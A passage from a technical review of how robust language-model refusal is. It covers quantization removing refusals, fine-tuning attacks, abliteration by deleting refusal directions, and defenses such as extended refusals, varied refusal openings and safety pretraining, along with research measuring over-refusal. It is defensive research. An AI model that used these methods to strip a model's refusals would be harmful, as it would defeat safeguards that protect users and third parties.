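| All | 51.0% | 84.7% |

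With the smaller $\alpha$, strengthening more directions worked better. With the larger $\alpha$, strengthening 100 directions worked best, and strengthening all of them gave no benefit. The researchers suspect that the weakest directions contain mostly noise, which would explain why amplifying them eventually does harm.

A separate comparison lends the dimension hypothesis some support. The researchers aligned four versions of Llama-2 7B on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on math problems. They measured how much of the safety update lay along its ten leading directions, as a fraction of its length:

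| Alignment examples | Fraction along ten directions | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 15% |

The model with the least concentrated update kept the most refusals, and the two with the most concentrated updates kept the fewest. But there are only four models, the fractions are close together, and the most robust model also had the most training data.

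LoX is therefore good evidence that strengthening refusal can protect it from fine-tuning without adding dimensions, at least in the weights of one model. Perin and colleagues did not measure how many directions refusal used in the activations, and LoX could have changed that number. Strength helps only when an attack changes the refusal signal by a limited amount. Directional ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, whether that component was 10 or 22.5.

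## Quantization: when rounding error removes refusal

In the quadratic model, spreading refusal over more directions does not change the average damage from random error. But rounding error depends on which numbers share a rounding grid, and a few unusually large numbers can make the error much larger for the rest. Refusal's position relative to those large numbers may therefore matter more than how many directions it is spread over.

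### Scales, outliers and the key-value cache

A quantizer replaces each number with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this as

$$Q(x) = s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{x-z}{s}\right) + z$$

The *scale* $s$ is the gap between grid values, and $z$ shifts the whole grid. With $b$ bits the grid has $2^b$ values, so numbers between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ need a scale of

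$$s = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

The error is at most $s/2$. Going from 4 bits to 3 cuts the number of gaps from 15 to 7, so the error roughly doubles.

Each entry of a vector is a *channel*. Suppose one channel ranges from −16 to 14 and another only from −0.8 to 0.7. If they share a 4-bit grid, the 16 grid points are 30/15 = 2 apart, and every value in the second channel rounds to 0. With its own scale, the second channel would have grid points 0.1 apart and keep most of its information. Channels like the first are called *outlier channels*, and most language models have a few.

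People can quantize a model's weights or its *key-value cache*. Weight quantization rounds the weights once, so the resulting error is the same for every prompt. The cache stores a key and a value that attention computes for each earlier token. To process a new token, attention compares it with the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines those tokens' values. Storing keys and values avoids recomputing them, but in long conversations they take up most of the memory. Quantizing the cache leaves the weights unchanged and adds an error that varies with the prompt.

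### How many refusals a compressed cache loses

Xu and colleagues rounded the keys and values in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench (520), HarmBench (320), XSTest (450 harmless and harmful prompts that look alike), IFEval (541 tests of instruction following) and a suite of their own (63). WildGuard judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The table gives the share of each model's original refusals on AdvBench that turned into compliance. The last column divides the model's perplexity at 3 bits by its original perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text:

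| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity ratio at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 10,700 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 4.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 2.6 |
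| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.5 |

No bit width below 8 was safe for all eleven models. Even 8 bits is not always safe, because some systems use 8-bit floating-point formats, whose values are unevenly spaced. In vLLM, a common program for running models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one such format and 7.1% with a more precise one.

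Ordinary quality checks would detect the largest losses of refusals, although Xu and colleagues describe the loss as silent, meaning that such checks would miss it. At 3 bits, the three models that lost the most refusals also had the three largest increases in perplexity. At 2 bits, every model lost at least half of its refusals, and its perplexity rose by a factor of about 10 or more.

Quantizing Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 bits damaged more than its refusals. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and its pass rate on IFEval fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. The judge labeled 97.2% of its replies to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, but only 10.0% of its replies to AdvBench's harmful requests. Human labels for a small sample agreed with the judge on AdvBench, so this reversal is probably real. At 8 bits, its IFEval pass rate had already fallen to 59.9%, while its refusals were almost intact.

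Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a silent loss than Mistral-7B, because its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% with only a modest rise in perplexity. Xu and colleagues use Mistral-7B as their main example because its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, while it stopped refusing 50 of the 328 requests it had originally refused. But its overall refusal rate only fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, so it must also have begun to refuse about 44 requests that it used to answer. Mixtral's overall rate did not change. Rounding changed many of Mistral-7B's and Mixtral's decisions in both directions without making either model much more compliant overall.

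### The energy ratio

Xu and colleagues explain the vulnerability of refusal by how little of the activation it takes up. Let $h$ be a vector with $d$ entries, and let $\Pi_S h$ be the part of it that lies in a safety subspace $S$ with $r$ dimensions. Suppose that rounding adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry. The noise then has an average squared length of $d\sigma^2$ in the whole space and $r\sigma^2$ in $S$, so the signal-to-noise ratios are

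$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{d\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_S = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h\rVert^2}{r\sigma^2}$$

Dividing the second by the first cancels the noise and leaves the *energy ratio*:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}_S}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}}} = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h\rVert^2 / r}{\lVert h\rVert^2 / d}$$

The ratio $\alpha$ is the average squared length per dimension inside $S$ divided by the average over the whole vector. Suppose $h$ has 4,096 entries with an average square of 10, and refusal uses one direction along which the squared component is 0.1. Then $\alpha = 0.1/10 = 0.01$. If the noise has a variance of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 for the whole vector but only 1 for refusal, so noise that barely disturbs the vector as a whole is as large as the refusal signal.

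The same imbalance can lead people to choose a grid that removes refusal. Wee and colleagues point out that most methods for choosing a grid minimize the squared difference between a layer's original and quantized outputs. If the vector in this example were such an output, removing its refusal component would add only about two millionths of the vector's squared length to that difference. Wee and colleagues instead used an objective that rewards keeping the quantized model close to the safety-trained model and away from the model before safety training. With 4-bit weights and activations, LLaMA-3.1-8B then scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, compared with 57.5 using the best earlier method and 62.6 before quantization.

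The energy ratio does not support the idea that refusal is fragile because it has few dimensions. If the squared component along each refusal direction is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 whether there is one direction or eight. Xu and colleagues state in their appendix that low dimension alone does not make a subspace more vulnerable, and if the whole vector lay along a single refusal direction, $\alpha$ would be 4,096. Spreading a fixed amount of signal over more directions lowers $\alpha$. A squared component of 0.8 gives $\alpha = 0.08$ in one direction but 0.01 when divided equally among eight. A later layer that combined the eight in the right proportions would recover the original signal-to-noise ratio, so at best the extra directions make no difference.

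The size of $\alpha$ in real models is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues infer values of 0.001 to 0.01 from the mismatch between lost refusals and perplexity, not from activations. In a more direct test, they measured how much of the rounding error at one layer lay along the refusal direction, and found 8.2 times as much in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. Most of that difference came from Qwen's total error, which was 4.5 times as large. The comparison is also hard to interpret because they computed the refusal direction in the residual stream, which has more entries than the keys and values in these models, and they do not explain how they projected one onto the other.

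### Does concentration predict the damage?

Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, leaving the rest at full precision, to see which layers refusal depends on. They used one scale for the whole layer, which is harsher than the separate scale for each token in the main tests. They then tried two repairs at the bit width where each model had begun to fail. One kept the first two layers at full precision, and the other gave each group of 64 channels its own scale.

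| Model | Layers that each cost over 10% of refusals | Largest loss from one layer | Bits in repair test | Lost without repair | First two layers protected | Scale for each 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 68.8% | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 42 | 5.4% | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 33 of 48 | 23.5% | 3 | 19.9% | n/a | 5.4% |

The layer counts are rough, and they measure component spread, not dimension. They come from the 63-prompt suite, of which Yi originally refused 34, so a layer needed to flip only four refusals to count as over 10%. On AdvBench, no single layer reduced Yi's refusals by more than 5.9%. The damage is still spread out, but "33 of 48 layers" overstates each layer's importance.

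The concentration of rounding damage in a few layers does not predict the bit width at which a model starts to fail. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B each have one dominant layer. Rounding only that layer with the harsher method removed 51.9% of the larger model's refusals. In the main tests, the smaller model collapsed at 4 bits, while the larger one lost only 1.2% of its refusals at 3 bits.

The number of layers that contribute to refusal may predict how abruptly a model fails, though the evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues give what they call a heuristic argument that if many layers contribute independently, some refusals will be much stronger than others and will fail at different noise levels, so the model should fail gradually. Gemma's failure rate rose from 0.8% to 91.8% in one quantization step, and Qwen-2.5-72B's from 1.2% to 98.4%, while Yi-1.5-9B failed more gradually. But Mixtral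 jumped from 11.4% to 93.1% even though 19 of its 32 layers were sensitive. Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse between 8 and 4 bits looks abrupt partly because that step makes the gaps between representable values 17 times as wide.

Concentration is most useful for repair. Protecting two layers preserved nearly all of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals and used 7% more cache memory. Xu and colleagues also class Gemma as concentrated, but protecting its first two layers hardly helped, and it needed finer quantization scales instead.

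#### Overlap with outliers

Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to outliers. If refusal depends on ordinary channels, a grid stretched to fit the outliers erases it, and finer scales restore it. If refusal depends on the outlier channels, the grid already suits them, so finer scales help little. To tell which case applies, they compared the loss at each model's most sensitive layer under one shared scale and under a separate scale for each channel. Separate scales prevented 100% of the loss in Gemma, 54.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 50.0% in Yi-1.5-9B.

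The repair chosen using this measure and the layer counts reduced the loss in all nine main models, but it was the same repair for seven of them, which makes the result less impressive. The measure also poorly predicts how much a repair will help. Qwen and Yi have similar values, but using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels prevented 73% of the loss in Yi and only 2% in Qwen.

The results for Qwen don't fit the explanation well either. On AdvBench, its value rose to 74.2%. The rule recommends finer scales above 70%, but that repair had failed. When the researchers rounded only the ordinary channels of Qwen's first layer, the model lost 75.1% of its refusals, compared with 16.1% when they rounded only the outliers.

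### Weakly held refusals

The energy ratio is an average, but a model refuses or answers one prompt at a time. In the threshold model used for steering, a prompt's *margin* $m = w^{\mathsf T}h - \theta$ is its distance above the refusal threshold $\theta$. If rounding adds normally distributed noise that changes the margin by a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, Xu and colleagues show that the chance of losing the refusal is

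$$P(\text{lost}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 2% for a margin of two standard deviations, 16% for one and 31% for half of one. Two models with the same number of refusal directions can therefore lose very different shares of their refusals, if one of them refuses more firmly.

This noise model fits Mistral-7B at 4 bits, where about as many decisions changed in one direction as in the other. It can't explain why Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Gemma lost 91.8%, because noise that is equally likely to help or hurt always has less than a 50% chance of removing a refusal, however large it is. In those cases the error must have pushed most harmful prompts the same way, or damaged the language model more generally.

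Studies of other systems have found that quantization can push margins in a common direction. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests a small decision-making model and fits the margin after quantization as $m' \approx cm + b$, where $m$ is the original margin. It cites Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that quantization shrinks the margins of language models, with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinking alone would never change a decision, because $cm$ has the same sign as $m$. In the small model, $c$ stayed close to 1, but $b$ fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. A downward shift like this could flip almost every refusal with a small margin.

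Broader evidence supports the idea that weakly held decisions change first. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the changed decisions had margins within two noise units of zero. But some language models acting as judges changed decisions with margins of three to five units, where normal noise would cause almost no changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also relates the number of changed decisions to the number of margins near zero.

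The evidence on refusal itself comes from an experiment by Razan and Shivam, described in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* They measured margins at the first token of the reply and found that 4-bit weights broke the refusals that had the smallest margins in the original model. Treating the rounding error as random noise in the weights predicted fewer changes than they observed.

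### Real rounding error against imitations

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise*, Ege Kaya tested in November 2026 whether quantizing a model's weights changes refusal because of the size of the rounding error or its particular pattern. The study covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one setting, the models continued a reply that already had eight compliant tokens, and in the other, they responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening.

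Quantization changed two of the three models, in opposite directions. With the forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, though with a wide margin of error. On the jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

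Kaya then made imitation errors. If $E$ is the difference between the quantized and original weights, the mirror image is $W - E$ instead of $W + E$. Three other imitations shuffled the entries of $E$ within small groups, and three replaced them with random noise of the same size. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
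|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the rounding error reversed its estimated effect, although neither result with the reversed error is significant on its own. The effect also grew roughly in proportion to the error. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict text hardly changed.

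Kaya concludes that each change depends on the specific rounding error and not on its size. This is true of the change's direction, but it doesn't show that rounding error is special. In Llama, the six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real error's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be another draw from the same wide distribution. Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough estimate of that distribution.

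The mirror result also shows where the quadratic model stops being useful. It predicts the same damage from a reversed error, because it assumes that refusal starts at its best. But Kaya's prompts lie near the boundary between refusing and complying. Llama answered 45% of the jailbreaks even before quantization. Near the boundary, a better approximation is

$$m' \approx m + g^{\mathsf T}\Delta$$

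where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $g$ is the gradient of the margin. Reversing $\Delta$ reverses the effect. For a single prompt, only the part of the error along $g$ matters, however many other directions refusal uses.

Different 4-bit methods leave different errors, so the number of bits is a poor predictor of the effect on refusal. AWQ, which uses sample activations to decide which weights to protect, changed Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) almost as much as plain rounding did, but had no significant effect on Llama (+1.0). Another common format, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect on either model.

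### The refusal direction survives

Compression usually leaves the refusal direction in place. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) repeated Arditi and colleagues' procedure on compressed versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. In every version, deleting one direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. After quantization, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as before. After pruning, which sets weights to zero, it usually came from a different position, and the pruned models were less safe. According to Kaya, the directions before and after quantization had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

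Quantization can make a model refuse less often even when its refusal direction barely changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and several weight formats. In ten quantized versions, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized version where it was measured, including a model with 1 billion weights whose refusal rate fell by 68 points.

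These results are compatible because quantization can leave the refusal direction unchanged while reducing how far prompts extend along it. In the toy example, harmful prompts average 7.8 along $r$. If the model refuses above 6 and quantization lowers that average to 5.8, the difference in means still points in the same direction, but the model stops refusing a typical harmful prompt.

Movement along the direction is not a reliable predictor either. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal, but several other changes moved them nearly as far without making the model more compliant. Kadadekar found that the neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that still refused.

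### Rotation changes the damage but not the dimension

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments comes close to holding dimension fixed. Before rounding to 2 bits, they rotated the keys and values within each attention head, which spreads the outliers over all the channels. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so refusal keeps the same number of directions and the same energy ratio. The full-precision model also keeps the same margins. The refusals lost still changed a great deal:

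| Model | Lost at 2 bits without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.2% | 92.4% |

The position of the vectors relative to the channels changed, which changed the rounding error. The dimension and the energy ratio stayed the same, so neither can explain these differences.

The total size of the error doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals either. Xu and colleagues also tested KIVI, a method that gives each key channel its own scale. In LLaMA-3.1-8B at 2 bits, KIVI barely changed the average squared error (1.07 in both cases) but cut the loss of refusals from 58.1% to 17.6%. In Gemma, the error fell by only 17%, while the loss fell from 91.8% to 2.9%. These results support the general claim that outliers matter because they determine where the error occurs, even if the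 overlap measure is unreliable for particular models.

Outliers help explain why some rounding methods do more harm than others, and margins help explain which refusals fail first. The number of refusal directions could still have a separate, smaller effect, but Xu and colleagues did not count them in any of the eleven models.

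## Refusal wording and training data

Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why refusal uses so few directions. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, training pushes the activations of all harmful prompts in the same direction. If this is right, developers could spread refusal over more directions by varying how the refusals begin.

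### From the first word to a direction

The argument concerns the moment when the model has read the whole prompt and is about to write the first token of its reply. The model scores each possible token $k$ by taking the dot product of the last layer's activation $h$ with a vector $w_k$ that belongs to that token, and it converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Training on a refusal that begins with token $r$ reduces the loss $-\log p_r$. The gradient of this loss with respect to $h$ is

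$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

Gradient descent moves against $g$, so it pushes the activation toward $w_r$ and away from the tokens the model currently predicts. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "I" 10%, and the training refusal begins with "I", the push is $0.9\,(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})$. For a prompt with probabilities of 70% and 30%, it is $0.7\,(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})$. The two pushes differ only in length, so deleting their shared direction would cancel both.

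Training changes an activation by changing the weights that produce it. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, $J$ holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size, one small training step changes the activation by about $-\eta JJ^{\mathsf T}g$. The factor $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ differs from prompt to prompt and can make the change differ from $-g$ in direction as well as size. Labunets therefore also measured the actual changes by taking one tiny training step on a single prompt, recording how far the activation moved, and restoring the weights.

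### What varied openings can add

To measure the variety of openings, Labunets builds a matrix with one row per training refusal. Each row has a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are the number of times each first token occurs. Its stable rank, which is their sum divided by the largest, is therefore

$$\operatorname{sr} = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

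where $N$ is the number of refusals, $c_{\max}$ is the count of the commonest first token and $f_{\max}$ is its share. For 80 refusals:

| Openings | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1 |
| Eight, used 10 times each | 12.5% | 8 |
| Eight, one used 45 times and the others 5 times each | 56% | 1.8 |

The stable rank depends only on the most common first token, so varied wording doesn't guarantee a high stable rank. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety dataset that uses 20 refusal templates to avoid overfitting to any one pattern. Six of the seven templates it gives as examples begin with "I". If the other 13 are similar, the stable rank is only about 1.2.

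The stable rank of the openings also overstates the variety of the pushes, because every push moves away from the opening the model currently expects. Suppose the model is certain to begin with "Sure" on every prompt, and the training refusals use $m$ other openings equally often. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the stable rank of the pushes is

$$\frac{2m}{m+1}$$

This number is 1 with one opening and 1.8 with eight, and it stays below 2 however many openings there are. Varied openings would still help against deletion. Deleting the average push removes everything with one opening, but with eight it leaves 66% of the length of each push. The pushes still share a large component, which an attacker could use for steering.

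Labunets saw a similar ceiling in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model had refused with replies beginning with "I", paired them with short refusals, varying the number of different openings from 1 to 16, and computed the gradients without training the model. At the last layer, the stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings but soon leveled off.

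### Back through the layers

Deleting a refusal direction from OLMo-2 1B works best when the direction comes from layers 7 to 10, so the variety created at the last layer has to reach the middle of the network. Training computes gradients backward from the last layer, multiplying by each layer's matrix of derivatives in turn. The theorem described earlier implies that if all prompts shared the same matrices, each multiplication could change the stable rank by a factor of at most $\kappa^2$.

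That guarantee weakens quickly over several layers because the limits multiply. With $\kappa = 2$ at each of eight layers, the stable rank could change by a factor of up to $4^8$, or 65,536. The matrices also differ between prompts, since attention depends on the input. Labunets acknowledges both problems and relies on measurements instead. In the test with 1 to 16 openings, the stable rank of the gradients at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as at the last layer. A single linear map fitted to all the prompts failed to reproduce about 35% of the gradients' squared magnitude at layer 7.

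The real activation changes behaved differently from the gradients. In a later test with different prompts for each number of openings, the stable rank of the real changes at layer 7 averaged 0.83 times its value at the last layer, so the earlier layers preserved most of their variety but didn't amplify it.

### How concentrated refusal is in OLMo-2 1B

Labunets measured the stable rank of refusal on seven sets of 60 prompts, after subtracting the average harmless activation. The values were around 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. Single training steps on refusals produced activation changes with similar stable ranks. Those steps moved the activations toward refusal, while steps on compliant replies or random English words moved them away. At layer 7, the leading direction of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

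This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had already learned to refuse. A training step that makes a refusal more likely will tend to use whatever direction the model already uses for refusing, however that direction arose.

Comparing released versions of the model also shows that stable rank can't be the only influence on robustness. The version without chat training rarely refused, and deleting a direction had little effect on it. The version with supervised fine-tuning had an effective refusal direction, and neither the direction nor its stable rank changed much in later versions. But deleting the direction removed much less refusal from the supervised version than from the versions that had also gone through preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

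### Different prompts, same model

Labunets next tested whether a higher stable rank makes refusal harder to delete. He used nine groups of 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that pairs prompts with written replies. The model refused all the prompts. The groups differed in how many different first tokens appeared in the dataset's own refusals, from 1 to 16.

Groups with more openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers. When Labunets deleted the difference in means, harmful answers increased less in those groups, and refusals fell slightly less.

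The results support a link between stable rank and ablation but don't establish its cause. The test used the same model throughout, so it doesn't show that training on varied openings protects a model. That model's own refusals also had much less varied openings than the dataset's. The groups contained different prompts, and the requests that drew varied refusals in the dataset may have covered more varied subjects, in which case an average direction would fit each prompt less well.

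### Forty chemistry questions

Labunets came closer to testing the cause by fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each used about equally often. With 40 refusals, the stable rank of the openings is 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 respectively.

Models that refuse more often can lose more refusals, so Labunets compared models at similar refusal rates, using the first saved version of each that refused at least 60% of the questions. As the number of refusal openings increased, the stable rank of the activations rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and deleting the difference in means removed fewer refusals. This matches the prediction, and unlike in the previous test, the prompts can't explain the result.

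Training time could still explain part of the difference, because the models needed different numbers of steps to reach 60%. Labunets tracked two of the models throughout training and found that deletion had its largest effect in a short period around the first peak in refusal, after which refusal became harder to delete. Deletion lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16, so the difference does not depend on the choice of one particular moment.

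The difference is still small, since those rates correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals on 40 questions. Labunets reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the peaks would vary by chance.

The stable rank could also have risen without any new refusal directions. Suppose the shift that all the prompts share has a squared length of 100, and the prompts also vary along 20 other directions with a squared value of 1 each. The stable rank is then 1.2. Halving the length of the shared shift cuts its squared length to 25 and raises the stable rank to 1.8, though nothing else has changed. Labunets matched the models' refusal rates but not the length of this shift, and notes that stable rank doesn't measure the strength of the refusal signal.

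All these results come from one small model family, tested on a few dozen English prompts at a time. Labunets always computed the refusal direction from the same prompts used to measure the attack, which favors the attacker. The theory covers only the first token of supervised refusals, so it doesn't apply directly to preference optimization or reinforcement learning. More varied refusals might explain why the newer OLMo release in Young's study resisted low-rank edits, but Young did not compare the two releases' training data.

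The most important gap is that Labunets deleted only one direction at a time. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared attacks on the released OLMo-2 1B, scoring the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The score was 0.320 after they deleted one direction, 0.484 after they deleted several, and 0.806 after an automated search over the layer, strength and rank of the edit. Even a model whose refusals have a stable rank of 1 to 3 can therefore withstand a simple deletion better than a thorough attack. Models trained on varied openings might also lose much of their advantage under a more thorough attack.

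### Wording also affects over-refusal

Repeated openings have a second cost, which Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured by changing only the form of the safety replies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, without any earlier chat training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The replies to the harmful requests explained what was wrong with the request, with different openings before the explanation. A language model then judged how often each trained model answered harmless questions that look harmful, from two test sets, and how often it answered harmful ones:

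| Opening before the explanation | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, OKTest | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate refusal | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| None | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Varying the refusals reduced over-refusal with no measured loss of safety. Leaving the refusals out reduced over-refusal further but let through slightly more of the harmful requests on one test. The "Thank you" opening contains no refusal, but it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the boilerplate. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening makes the model more likely to react to superficial cues, such as the word "kill", than to the meaning of the request.

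This fits the idea that one repeated opening ties many different prompts to the same response. Kim and Kim did not measure dimension or delete any directions, so it is unknown whether the models with less over-refusal would also resist abliteration.

### Extended refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole reply rather than just its opening. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal in the activations, so they trained models on *extended refusals*, in which the model gives a neutral overview of the subject, refuses, and then explains the ethical reasons. For example, a reply to a request for phishing techniques begins by explaining what email spoofing is.

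GPT-4o wrote extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers to preserve the models' other abilities. After fine-tuning three chat models on this data, they abliterated both the original and the fine-tuned versions. They tried directions from every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The refusal rates are for 550 harmful questions, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge:

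| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after abliteration | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

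Abliteration lowered the refusal rate by about 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by at most 9 in the fine-tuned ones. In two of the three models, it also damaged general knowledge more after the extended training, which helps the defender because an attacker has to give up some of the model's usefulness. But Qwen2.5 3B kept almost all of its refusals and lost only half a point on MMLU, so the attack can fail without doing much damage to the model's general knowledge.

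The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, which isn't quite the same as counting refusals. A reply that stops after the neutral overview or becomes incoherent could count as a refusal. About 11% of the abliterated Llama model's replies were incoherent. Llama Guard 3 gave similar rates, between 89.3% and 94.6%, but it also judges safety rather than refusal.

#### Why the attack may have failed

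Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions, but did not measure the rank or dimension of refusal in any model. They infer this from the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, abliteration reduced this distance by 38% in the original model and by 13% in the fine-tuned version.

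The distance between two averages can't show how many directions a behavior uses, because the line between them has only one direction. The distance also doesn't predict refusal here. After abliteration, it was 83 in the original Llama-2, which refused 20.7% of the questions, and 61 in the version with extended refusals, which refused 92.7%.

Varied first words are one possible explanation. Extended refusals begin with the subject of the request, so their openings should differ far more than those of standard refusals. Labunets's theory would then predict a higher stable rank.

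Timing is another possible explanation. A standard refusal begins with the first word, so the model's activations at the end of the prompt must already encode the decision to refuse. A model trained on extended refusals can begin with a neutral overview and switch to refusing many tokens later. The attack computes its directions from the prompt, where the difference between harmful and harmless requests may reflect starting an overview more than refusing. If so, refusal could still depend on one direction, which an attacker might find in activations later in the reply.

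The extra safety training may also have helped regardless of the form of the refusals. Refusal rose from about 93% to 100% in both Qwen models before any attack. The researchers did not fine-tune the same models on short refusals to the same prompts, which they needed to do to separate the effect of the wording from that of the training. They also deleted only one direction at a time. Brugere and colleagues point out that the study did not compare extended refusals with any other defense.

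### Safety pretraining

Developers can also introduce safety much earlier, while a model is still learning from large amounts of text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested a series of models built this way. All were versions of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, and they differed in their training data. The possible ingredients were:

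- a filter that kept only text rated safe
- unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary stories
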